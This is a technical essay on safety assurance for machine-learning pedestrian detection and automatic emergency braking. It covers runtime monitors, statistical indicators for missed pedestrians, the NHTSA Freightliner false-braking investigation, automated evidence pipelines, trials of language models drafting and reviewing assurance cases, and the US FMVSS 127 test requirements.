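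Conditional safety certificates let the vehicle choose between versions of the safety argument without changing the argument itself. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers certify several variants of a function before release, each with a guarantee and a list of what it demands from other systems and the surroundings. In use, the vehicle checks which demands are met at that moment.

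Their example is a truck that automatically follows another at a short distance. The safe distance, given by the RSS formula, depends on the following truck's reaction time, which depends on the radio link. Suppose both trucks drive at 80 km/h, and the following truck may accelerate at 1 m/s² before it reacts. It then brakes at 5 m/s², while the leading truck can brake at up to 6 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the safe distance is 11 m. If rain disturbs the link and the reaction time rises to 0.5 s, the safe distance is 22 m. A certificate for the worst case would require 22 m at all times, which would waste fuel in good weather. The conditional certificate allows 11 m as long as the link is good. However, it can only handle changes that the engineers anticipated, so it would not cover the new scooters.

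Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update the confidence in a single claim, in their case that a network detects traffic cones. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In each window of ten images, an image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones. With r good images and s violations,

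belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Ten good images give a belief of 0.83 and leave the remaining 0.17 as uncertainty. The method combines this result with the existing confidence in the claim. Good windows raise that confidence gradually, while a violation lowers it immediately, and by more than ordinary Bayesian statistics would lower it.

This caution is sensible, but the confidence recovers as the car passes cones that are easy to see. The network has not changed, so it will miss the same difficult arrangement again. The researchers also tested the method in a simulator, where the true positions of the cones are available, as they are not to a car on the road.

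There is little practical experience with any of this. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work beside people, describes practical applications as scarce. Denney and Pai have a prototype that marks indicators green or red, but their numbers are only illustrative.

### Unfamiliar pedestrians as a worked example

SMIRK's case depends on the assumption that real pedestrians look enough like those in the training data. In the verification images, the anomaly detector rejected the construction worker far more often than the other figures, which already cast doubt on this assumption.

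A suitable indicator is the share of encounters with roadworkers in which the anomaly detector rejects a correct detection. The unit should be an encounter rather than an image, because successive images of one person are not independent. Somebody also has to review stored images to establish who was there.

Suppose the case claims a rejection rate of at most 2%, and the true rate for roadworkers is 9%. The limits below keep the chance of a false breach at about 5% or less:

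| Roadworkers encountered | Rejections expected at 2% | Rejections that count as a breach | Chance of noticing a true rate of 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 3 | 27% |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| 200 | 4 | 8 | over 99% |

About 100 encounters with roadworkers are enough, but if one pedestrian in 100 is a roadworker, the fleet has to meet about 10,000 pedestrians. An indicator for all pedestrians would be nearly useless here, because the roadworkers would raise the average only from 2% to 2.07%, and detecting that reliably would take about 440,000 encounters. The developer therefore has to guess in advance which groups might cause trouble.

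Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a monthly check on new data would raise one about every 20 months, and a developer who checks 20 groups each month should expect about one a month. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but require more encounters to detect a real breach.

The engineers do not need to wait for 100 encounters before investigating the cause. One rejected image of a roadworker is enough, because the anomaly detector no longer learns and will reject the same image every time they replay it. However, a single rejection is little evidence of how common the problem is.

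Once the breach is clear, the engineers can change the system, the requirement or the stated domain, the three kinds of repair that Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish. Excluding roadworks from the domain would be easiest, but cars would still encounter roadworkers. Switching off the anomaly detector would stop it from rejecting detections of roadworkers, but the network alone exceeds the limit for false positives. The best repair is probably to retrain the anomaly detector with pictures of people in work clothes. Until that is ready, the car could respond to a rejected detection with a warning or partial braking, if the developer has already tested that variant.

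### What may change without human review

A car can switch to another mode in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to review a safety argument. An automatic switch is therefore acceptable only if the developer has argued before release that the new mode is safe. Conditional certificates follow this principle.

| Change | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed of an automated vehicle, or switch to a tested mode | Seconds | The vehicle, by rules approved before release |
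| Switch the function off for one journey and inform the driver | Seconds to minutes | The vehicle, by the same kind of rules |
| Block the function in certain places, or ground the fleet | Hours to days | The operator's safety managers |
| Change an indicator's limit or revise a claim | Weeks | Engineers and an independent reviewer |
| Release a retrained network | Weeks to months | The same people as for the first release |

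The times are rough estimates. Several of the actions come from Ratiu and colleagues, who propose them for automated vehicles. An emergency braking system in a human-driven car has fewer options because it cannot keep the car at a lower speed. Blocking full braking under a bridge that often triggers it would prevent false braking there, but would also leave the driver to respond to a real obstacle.

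Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations, so that the system does not switch back and forth. This delay is reasonable for decisions about retraining, but a car whose camera has just failed should react at once.

Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge (2023), in *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, propose more automation, with software that would generate claims from sensor data during operation and update the structure of the argument. They acknowledge that some of the necessary checks may take too much computing for a system that has to react in real time. A more basic problem is that if a program rewrites the argument to fit the latest data, nobody independent has judged whether the new argument is any good.

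### Which evidence survives retraining

An engineer who changes one part of a case may have to change many others. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a ripple effect and notes that standards demand revisions but offer little advice on how to make them. For a retrained pedestrian detector in the same car and the same design domain, the effect would be roughly as follows:

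| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements for the whole car | Still valid |
| Tests of how hard the car brakes | Still valid |
| Checks of the training data | Valid for the old images; new images need the same checks |
| Verification images | Reusable only if they did not guide the retraining |
| Verification results and confidence threshold | Needed again |
| Tests of the anomaly detector | Needed again, because it examines the boxes that the network draws |
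| Accuracy and speed on the car's own computer | Needed again |
| Joint tests with a monitor | Needed again, because its coverage may have fallen |
| Kilometres driven without a failure | Evidence about the old network only |

The entry on verification images matters for SMIRK because if the developers add the construction worker to the training data, they can no longer use him to test how the system handles unfamiliar people. They would need a new figure that is in neither the network's training data nor the anomaly detector's. Retraining only the anomaly detector would at least keep the network's own test results valid.

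Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that the update followed a verified procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that the indicators are within limits set in advance. Records show who approved the revised case.

Comparing the new network's miss rate with the old one's can be misleading. If the old network misses one sign in 5,000 and the new one misses two, a test with 5,000 signs will on average show one miss for the old network and two for the new. That difference is not statistically significant, even though the true miss rate has doubled. It is more informative to run both networks on the same recordings and inspect every encounter that only the new one gets wrong. This also tests Popov and Strigini's condition that an update should correct failures without introducing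 new ones, at least for the recorded situations.

The indicators also need review. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to consider revising them with each software update, and to link the data to the software version that produced it. Without that link, good results from the old network could hide poor results from the new one.

### The Freightliner investigation

Regulators without direct measurements of false braking can learn of it from complaints. In May 2023, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that the emergency brake had activated with no obstacle on the road. Trucking Dive reported that some drivers described false braking near bridges and overhead signs. NHTSA had no reports of crashes at that point.

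By October 2025, when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, it had 347 reports. Only three of the 24 reports involving a crash had come to the agency directly, and the other 21 came from the manufacturer, Daimler Trucks. The complaints had revealed the problem but were a poor indication of how serious it might be.

The agency also compared four braking systems. Three generations of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system failed at similar rates, while a competing system, OnGuard, had significantly fewer claims on the same truck models and model years. The difference makes it less likely that the complaints merely reflect how truck drivers feel about emergency braking, although different fleets may have chosen the two products.

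None of this gives a rate of false braking per kilometre, because drivers don't report every event and the reports don't include the distance driven by trucks without trouble. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), sent almost three years after the investigation began, NHTSA asked Daimler for the data stored at each reported incident, including the truck's speed, how long and how hard it braked, and whether the emergency system gave the command. The agency also asked for the software versions, the hazard analyses and any requirement that limits the false positive rate. The request for logs covers the reported incidents, not every activation in the fleet, so the answers may not give a rate unless Daimler has already calculated one.

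An indicator could have measured that rate early, because false braking is easier to count in a large fleet than missed pedestrians. Suppose the 250,000 trucks each drive 100,000 km a year and brake falsely at full force once in 10 million km. That would be about 200 events a month, enough to compare software versions or find the bridges where the events cluster. Engineers would still have to separate false braking from justified braking, and the parties may disagree about which situations count. In 2023, according to The Columbian, Daimler said that a steel trench plate did not represent real-world driving. NHTSA's later request lists construction plates among the road features to report.

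Daimler's answers were due on June 8, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026) gave the company until July 13 for seven of the 16 questions, including those on how the system works and how Daimler tried to prevent false braking. In late November 2026, three and a half years after the first 18 complaints, Land Line's *Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026) reported that the investigation was still active.

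## What automated evidence collection would require

A manufacturer that automatically collected the kind of evidence NHTSA requested from Daimler could compare each item with the assurance case as soon as the item arrived. This would require every step between an event on the road and a claim in the case to be machine-readable.

### From an event to a claim

One of SMIRK's requirements is that its pedestrian recogniser miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. The evidence for it goes through these steps:

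| Step | What a program must be able to read | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The scenario and its settings, or the time, place and conditions of a real drive | A script moves a pedestrian at a given distance, speed and angle |
| Recording | Sensor data and the system's outputs, with the versions of the network, software and data | Camera images, ten a second |
| Label | What was really there, and who or what determined it | The simulator marks every pixel that belongs to the pedestrian |
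| Metric | The exact formula, the distance range and the groups of people | Misses divided by all images within 50 m |
| Check | The limit and the amount of data needed | 2,927 / 92,592 = 3.2%, below 7% |
| Link | An identifier for the claim, and the conditions in which the evidence applies | Letter codes for the AMLAS artefacts |
| Alert | Who must act, how soon, and what the car does in the meantime | Not needed for a research system |

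The metric needs an exact definition because small differences in the definition change the result. Borg and colleagues divide the correct detections within 80 m by all images in that range, including those that show only a cube or a pyramid, which gives a detection rate of 94.4%. Dividing by only the images that show a pedestrian would give 98.0%. Both figures are above the 93% limit, but a program that compared one of them with a limit meant for the other could reject a good network or pass a bad one.

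Copying results by hand also causes errors. The SMIRK paper twice gives the number of misses within 50 m as 2,927, but once gives it as 2,972, the number within 80 m. A program that wrote test results directly into the report would avoid such errors. The test also allowed 3% of sequences to have repeated misses, while the requirement allows 1%. Storing each limit in only one place would have prevented this mismatch.

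Automating a check does not help if the check is too coarse. SMIRK meets the 7% limit on missed pedestrians on average, but it misses the construction worker in about 9% of the images within 50 m, and a nightly check of the average would not detect this.

### Traceability and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

Traceability means that an engineer or a program can follow the links from a claim to the exact evidence for it, and back. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. When one of those documents changes, somebody has to find every claim that depends on it.

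A GSN diagram is of limited help in automating evidence collection, because it often represents evidence only as a box with a report's name. *ACCESS* (2024) notes that the common diagram notations do not support links to the documents. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes software standards, developed the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) to support such links. A metamodel defines the kinds of elements a model may contain and how they may refer to each other.

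SACM divides an assurance case into packages. For SMIRK, an argument package would hold the claim that the recogniser misses at most 7% of pedestrians. An artefact package would hold the test result, the version of the network and the names of the engineers who ran the test. A terminology package would hold SMIRK's restricted definition of "pedestrian". A program could then list every claim that depends on test results from an old version of the network.

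*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) notes that earlier methods needed a separate model to connect an argument with its evidence, whereas SACM has these links built in. Some tools already use them, including ACME, which *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) describes. ACME can link a claim to a single element of an engineering model, check the linked files automatically and identify which parts of the case a change affects.

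Tools have lagged behind the SACM specification. According to *ACCESS*, nobody had yet achieved the complete model-based assurance cases that SACM makes possible. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.4 as a beta for information only, so developers who want to comply should follow the last formal version. SACM organises evidence, but it does not calculate a miss rate or ensure that a traceable test is the right one.

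### What engineers have already automated

In a simulator, most of these steps can run without people. SMIRK's scripts set up each scenario, save the images and turn the simulator's pixel labels into boxes. One full run produces about 185 GB, and anybody with the simulator can repeat it. Each system test logs seven quantities:

- the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the time and the distance at which the radar first triggered
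- the time and the distance at which the car began to brake
- whether the car hit the pedestrian, and at what speed

A program can turn these numbers into a verdict because the script determines what is on the road.

Borg and colleagues also check the images automatically, using an open-source tool called Great Expectations. Some rules are simple, such as requiring every bounding box to lie inside its image. Others compare distances, positions and colours with reference values, so a batch of night images would stand out. These checks catch a broken script, but they would reveal a shortage of roadworkers in the images only if a rule covered it.

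Even labels from a simulator can mislead. In one image, most of the pedestrian was out of view, and a single pixel below the visible arm probably made the "true" box much taller. The network's smaller box looked reasonable but counted as a false positive.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automate the last part of the chain for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. They describe the robot in a mathematical model with probabilities, and list the properties they want to check in a file. Whenever somebody saves that file, a plug-in goes through these steps:

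1. It runs PRISM, a program that calculates whether the model has each property, or how likely it is to have it.
2. It extracts the results from PRISM's text output.
3. It generates a new GSN argument with one goal for each property. The formal property becomes the context, and PRISM's result becomes the evidence.

The engineers don't have to copy numbers or redraw diagrams, but they still link the results of a second verification tool and add placeholders for evidence from operation by hand. They have yet to build the monitors that would reopen a goal when an assumption fails in use. The robot is also much easier to verify than a pedestrian detector, because its model has few enough states for PRISM to cover them all.

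Companies that run machine-learning services have automated a different part, deciding whether to release a new model. Their models pass through a chain of programs that includes a release gate, which blocks any version that fails a check. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such controls. In one approach, engineers translate legal and safety requirements into rules that a program evaluates before each release. The rules can require a minimum score and a verifiable record of the data and settings used to produce the model, and the program exports the results in a standard format for auditors. A carmaker could use such a gate to block any network that nobody has tested with its monitor.

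Nirujan and colleagues found that these controls usually cover isolated parts of the process and rarely connect what happens in operation with the evidence that auditors see. Many of the studies describe only designs or prototypes.

### A missed pedestrian leaves no record

Labeling data from the road is the hardest step to automate. When a network misses a pedestrian, its log looks the same as it would on an empty road. False braking is easier to find because the car records that it braked.

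Developers therefore need another source of information about who was there. Each of the possible sources tends to overlook certain misses:

| Source | Sign of a possible miss | Misses it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A second sensor | It detects an obstacle where the network detects none | Those in conditions where both fail |
| The driver | The driver brakes hard while the system does nothing | Those where the driver is distracted or the pedestrian gets out of the way |
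| A new version running silently | The old and the new version disagree | Those that both versions share |
| A stronger model applied to recordings | It finds a pedestrian whom the car's network missed | Those that nobody recorded, or that are hard for both models |
| Crash reports | The car hit somebody without braking | Those that did not end in a reported crash |

Engineers can use a second sensor to estimate how often the network misses pedestrians, but the estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same people. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 pedestrians, 2,000 of them in rain. The network misses 1% in dry weather and 10% in rain, for a total of 280 people, or 2.8%. The second sensor finds 99% of pedestrians in dry weather but only half of those in rain. The network missed about 179 of the 8,920 people the second sensor found, so the estimated miss rate is 2.0%. Analysing wet and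 dry drives separately would help, but engineers can separate only the conditions they have thought of and recorded.

Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, use a second method of detection instead of a second sensor. Their monitor for a self-parking car estimates depth and motion from the camera and compares them with the detector's output. The monitor and detector can still fail together because both rely on the camera. When the researchers put animals into the simulated car park, the detector usually missed them because its training data contained none. The monitor raised its risk level, and the car stopped. The researchers propose collecting images of animals after such alarms and retraining the detector with them.

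SMIRK's radar can play a similar role, because each radar contact that the network does not confirm could be a missed pedestrian. On a real road, most of these contacts would be signs, bins and parked cars, so someone would have to sort them. If the radar misses a pedestrian, that person does not appear in either log.

**The driver's own braking.** A driver who brakes hard while the system does nothing may have seen someone the network missed. Distracted drivers don't provide this signal, and attentive drivers tend to brake early. If a driver at 50 km/h brakes for a pedestrian 60 m away, the time to collision is 4.3 s, and SMIRK would not yet have checked the camera, so its inaction is not an error. Once the car has slowed down, engineers can't observe whether the network would have found the pedestrian a second later, although they can simulate the rest of the encounter.

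In shadow mode, a new version of the software processes live sensor data in customers' cars, but its commands do not reach the brakes. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) names Tesla as the first company to openly propose shadow mode as a way of selecting data from mass-produced cars. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that the software's output is compared with the real surroundings and the driver's decisions. A driver's mistake can therefore make a correct output look wrong.

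Shadow mode works well for detecting false braking. If the silent version commands full braking and the driver carries on without trouble, the command was probably unnecessary, and it put nobody at risk because the car did not act on it.

For missed pedestrians, shadow mode is better at comparing two versions than at measuring either one. Suppose the old version misses 100 pedestrians and the new one misses 80, including 60 that both miss. The versions then disagree about 60 others, of whom the old version misses 40 and the new one 20. Reviewers who label these disagreements correctly will find that the new version misses 20 fewer people, but they will count only 20 of its 80 misses.

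A larger, more capable model in a data centre can relabel the recordings later. It has more time for each image and can also use the images that followed. Once a pedestrian is plainly visible at 20 m, a program can trace the same person back to the images from 60 m, where the car's network detected nobody.

The stronger model's errors limit what this method can establish. If it also misses half of the people the car's network misses, the measured miss rate will be half the true one. If it falsely detects a pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000, these false detections will look like misses by the car's network, at five times the rate Pai allows for signs. Human reviewers can check the apparent misses because there are few. To find the people both models missed, reviewers must also watch a random sample of clips in which neither model detected anyone.

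That sample has to be large. Suppose one ten-second clip in 100 contains an encounter with a pedestrian. A limit of one miss in 5,000 encounters means two misses in a million clips. By the 3/p rule, reviewers would have to watch 1.5 million clips without finding a miss. That would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of work for one person. A large carmaker could afford this, but reviewers also overlook pedestrians when they are tired.

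Crashes are the outcome that matters most, but crash reports reveal few missed pedestrians and reveal them late. If one miss in 100 ends in a reported crash, five reported crashes suggest about 500 misses. But the one-in-100 rate is a guess, and a report without the camera images can't show whether the network or the brakes failed.

Developers can combine these sources and test each one in staged encounters with dummies, where they know what was present. If a second sensor finds 90% of the dummies that the network misses, developers can adjust the figures from the road for the 10% it fails to find. This correction is accurate only to the extent that the dummies resemble the people whom the network misses in traffic.

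### Estimating a rate from selected recordings

Cars can't upload everything they record, so they have to select what to send. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* lists triggers for this, including particular image contents, disagreement with a silent version of the software, the driver's actions, and an anomaly detector trained on normal driving. These triggers find failures well, but the number they find depends on the triggers as well as on the network.

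To estimate a rate, the developer has to know how likely the car was to store each kind of event:

estimated number of misses = Σ 1/πᵢ

The sum is over the misses that reviewers found, and πᵢ is the probability that the car would store a recording like that of miss i. Suppose the cars keep every recording in which the radar and the camera disagree, and a random one in 1,000 of the rest. Reviewers find 30 misses among the disagreements and two in the random sample. The estimate is 30 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,030 misses, whereas the developer would have counted only 30 without the random sample. Almost all of the estimate comes from two recordings, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 7,300.

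The developer also needs the total number of encounters, or at least the kilometres driven in each kind of weather and on each kind of road. Cars therefore have to report uneventful trips too, even if they send only a few numbers.

To keep test data out of training, a pipeline can assign each recording to the training set or the test set as it arrives, before anyone has seen the result. Similar recordings have to go into the same set. When Borg and colleagues divided their development data, they kept all images from a video sequence together so that almost identical images would not appear in both parts. On real roads, the same person may cross in front of the same car every morning, so dividing by place or vehicle is safer.

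### Trust, storage and privacy

A fault in a tool can turn a failed test into a pass. The plug-in by Abeywickrama and colleagues finds PRISM's results by searching for certain text patterns, so a change in PRISM's wording could break it. A missing result should therefore count as a failure. Otherwise, a lost data connection could look like a month without a miss. Developers can also test the pipeline by giving it a deliberately damaged network and checking that the alert arrives.

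Manufacturers benefit from good results, so an assessor needs to know that nobody has altered the records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The car can calculate a hash for each recording, sign it with a secret key and send it to somebody outside the company. If the car also numbers the recordings consecutively, the assessor can see whether any are missing. These measures protect a record only from the moment the car signs it, so they don't help with an event the car never stored or a label that was already wrong.

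The amount of data is a practical obstacle. SMIRK's camera has a low resolution by current standards, 752 by 480 pixels, but at ten colour images a second it produces about 39 GB an hour without compression. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce almost 4 million GB daily. A ten-second clip takes up only 108 MB, so a car can hold the last few seconds in memory and save them when something triggers a recording. Compression reduces the size further, but it alters the pixels and may change the network's output, so the car has to store the original output with the images.

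The pictures also show people who never agreed to appear in them. Blurring their faces has the same drawback as compression. With federated learning, each car trains on its own images and sends back only the changes to the model, so the images stay private, but no reviewer can check the labels. Privacy also conflicts with fairness. Reporting results separately for each group would reveal a problem like SMIRK's with the construction worker, but it requires labels for characteristics such as age or disability, which many people would not want a carmaker to record.

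### Language models as authors and reviewers

Much of an assurance case is text, so researchers have tried to automate the writing. An early trial, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), tested how well GPT-4 understood GSN and whether it could produce parts of a safety case. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether a language model could find defeaters in two case studies. A model relying only on its training can write a convincing argument about a product that does not exist, so later work connects the model to a company's own documents.

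*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes using a model to write assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The paper is about security, but the method would be much the same for safety. The model receives one legal requirement and a short description of the product, searches the company's documents, adjusts its search terms according to what it finds, and writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The researchers ran it on their own computers so that no confidential document left the project.

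The model drafted 70 assurance cases for seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) referred to a source. These references were to 42 different sources, an average of about seven per source. The 86% measures only traceability, because a source can be referenced and still fail to support the claim. The 49 pieces of evidence without a source may help identify gaps in the documentation.

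They therefore trained a second, smaller model to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Its training examples came from 40 of the generated cases, and its test examples from an independent auditor's records. It was right on 88% of the test examples, but there were only 24, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. The person responsible for the product, who is also one of the paper's authors, reviewed a sample of the model's verdicts and considered only 42% technically correct. Both samples are small, but together they give little reason to leave the judgement to this model.

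In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu and colleagues tested four general-purpose models as reviewers of existing GSN cases from medicine, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and included them in the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found real weaknesses, but they also invented some, and part of their advice was too general to be useful. The researchers conclude that people still have to check the reviews.

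Writing defeaters is a promising task for a language model, which has no stake in the product and can produce hundreds of doubts. It is harder to tell which ones are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had rated, on a scale from 0 to 2, how well each defeater described the flaw, its place in the argument and the reason for concern.

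The reviewers often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.02 and 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program mainly on the defeaters the reviewers agreed on and tested it on the rest. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1, which appears to count a match with either reviewer. A program that gave every defeater a 2 would match at least one reviewer about 93% of the time, according to a calculation from the published ratings. The trained program did nearly that, giving a 2 in 169 of 184 ratings. Its agreement with each reviewer separately was poor, with a kappa between −0.09 and 0.34.

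GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the best models of late 2026 would probably write better arguments and find more serious doubts than any of the models in these studies. Even with better models, it would still be unclear what counts as a good defeater when two experts can't agree.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) suggests a more modest improvement. For each defeater, developers record why they included or dismissed it, what they assumed in judging it, and how much it could damage the argument. An assessor can then check the reasons for a dismissal, whether a person or a program raised the doubt. The proposal is partly a response to superficial defeaters, which make a case look more thorough than it is and which a language model can very easily produce.

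### Judgements that remain with people

A program can confirm that a piece of evidence exists, is up to date and meets its limit. It is harder to determine whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. One of the claims about the nuclear inspection robot is that a warning level of radiation always makes it switch to its cautious mode. The property that Abeywickrama and colleagues give for this is

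P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

where rad = 1 means warning-level radiation, sw = 1 means cautious mode, and F means "at some point". The formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in cautious mode during a warning at least once. A robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next could satisfy it. PRISM would check the formula correctly, and the plug-in would attach the result to a claim that it does not establish. A good language model might notice the mismatch if somebody asked it to look, but nothing in the pipeline does so.

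Collecting evidence automatically does not establish that the evidence is sufficient. For 11 of the 17 properties in the robot's list, PRISM returns only a number, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone. The generated argument can display that number, but how low it should be depends on how much risk the operator, the regulator and the public will accept.

For a pedestrian braking system, engineers have to decide, for example, whether the simulated figures look enough like real people, whether the list of groups to check is complete, and whether a remaining doubt is small enough to accept. Ikhwantri and colleagues leave comparable decisions to experts, since their method checks whether the text of the evidence supports a claim, not whether the evidence is correct. If SMIRK were on sale, a program could report within a day that SMIRK was failing to detect too many roadworkers.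 Someone at the company would still have to decide how to respond, and answer for that decision after an accident.

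## What regulators and standards require before sale and in use

A regulator can judge a braking system by running fixed tests on it or by examining the developer's assurance case. Fixed tests set the same target for every manufacturer and give a clear result, but only for the situations tested. An assurance case can cover any situation the developer and the assessor think of, but whether it is accepted depends on their judgement. Regulators rely mostly on tests for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, but increasingly require something like an assurance case for self-driving vehicles.

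### The tests in the US standard

FMVSS 127 is the US safety standard for emergency braking in new cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. NHTSA issued it in May 2024. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the agency doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but can test it afterwards.

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the tests. In the first eight, the car must brake without touching the target. In the last two, it must not brake hard.

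| Situation | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h; 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead driving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h; 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead starts to brake, 12–40 m away | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
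| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Day |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Day |

The best-known requirement is that the car avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), but the test assumes the driver also brakes. One second after the warning, testers press the brake pedal hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. Without driver braking, the limit is 50 mph (80 km/h). The system must also operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, but the tests don't go that high.

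The test conditions include darkness but are otherwise nearly as narrow as SMIRK's design domain. Testers use clean sensors and a dry road, with no rain or fog, no low sun ahead and nothing else within 7.4 m of the car's path. All the pedestrians are copies of one adult mannequin and one child mannequin. A detector that often missed road workers, as SMIRK's did, could therefore pass every test.

### No contact, on any run

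The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to relax the standard. NHTSA rejected most of the requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

One request was to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly because carmakers feared that a no-contact rule would cause more false braking. NHTSA replied that the petitioners had no compelling evidence that a no-contact rule would increase false braking while a 10 km/h allowance would not. The stopping distances support NHTSA's reply, because the allowance would barely change when a car has to brake. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 0.5 m to slow from 10 km/h to a stop, and at 80 km/h it covers that distance in 0.02 s. The Alliance itself estimated that weather and road temperature can change the stopping distance by much more, 2.5 to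 3 m.

The carmakers also wanted several attempts at each test, so that a car could pass by succeeding in, for example, five runs out of seven. This would have weakened the standard much more. A car that hits the target in one run out of ten would meet that rule 97% of the time, but it would get through seven runs without contact only 48% of the time. NHTSA said its older brake standard allows repeated attempts because human test drivers vary, whereas in FMVSS 127 tests either a robot applies the brakes or the driver doesn't brake at all.

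The standard's single-failure rule can push carmakers to build better brakes than its tests can verify. To have a 95% chance of passing 50 runs, a car must touch the target in no more than about one run in 1,000. Yet by the 3/p rule, 50 runs without contact would show only that the rate is below about 6%, and only on a test track.

The Alliance calculated that, in the test with the hidden child, a narrow car would normally have 0.35 s to identify the child and start braking, but only 0.15 s if every permitted set-up error shortened the time. NHTSA confirmed the problem and moved the parked cars further from the car's path. At ten images a second, 0.35 s allows three or four images. A rule like Pai's, which requires six detections, would be too slow, so this test favours systems that brake on very little evidence.

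The false-activation tests do little to limit unnecessary braking. A car passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g, so it could needlessly lose about 11 mph in two seconds and still comply. That is similar to the milder Tesla slowdowns. Harder false braking would fail the test only if a steel plate or a gap between parked cars triggered it. In the May 2024 rule (published on govinfo), NHTSA discussed using documents about the development process or data stored by the vehicle instead of these tests. The standard requires neither, although fleet data would give a far better estimate of the rate of false braking.

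### What the malfunction warning can catch

The system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including poor performance caused solely by a blocked sensor. If it finds one, or if it lowers its performance below what the tests require, it must show the driver a warning light.

This light would usually not warn the driver when a learned component works as built but fails to detect a pedestrian, because no part has broken and the system has not deliberately reduced its performance. NHTSA clarified in 2024 that the system does not have to detect every condition that could reduce its function. A system whose network cannot recognise people in work clothes would still pass a typical test of such a light, which the agency says creates an obvious failure, for example by disconnecting the power.

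The standard also uses the track tests to determine whether performance is adequate. A car that stops for the mannequins but not for a person who looks quite different from them may therefore have no malfunction in the legal sense.

A developer could connect a run-time monitor to the warning light. If the monitor detects a dirty lens, the system may reduce its function or switch itself off, as long as it informs the driver. Toyota argued that this option matters because a misaligned sensor could cause false braking if the system had to stay on. Reducing function or switching off is a suitable fallback only for lasting conditions.

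Carmakers asked NHTSA to define "malfunction" and publish a test for it. The agency declined to define the term because any list of faults would leave out many, and what counts as a malfunction depends on each system's design.

### The proposed delay

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to give carmakers two more years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the new dates:

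| Manufacturer | Deadline in force | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Major carmakers | September 1, 2029 | September 1, 2031 |
| Small-volume manufacturers, final-stage manufacturers and companies that alter new vehicles | September 1, 2030 | September 1, 2032 |

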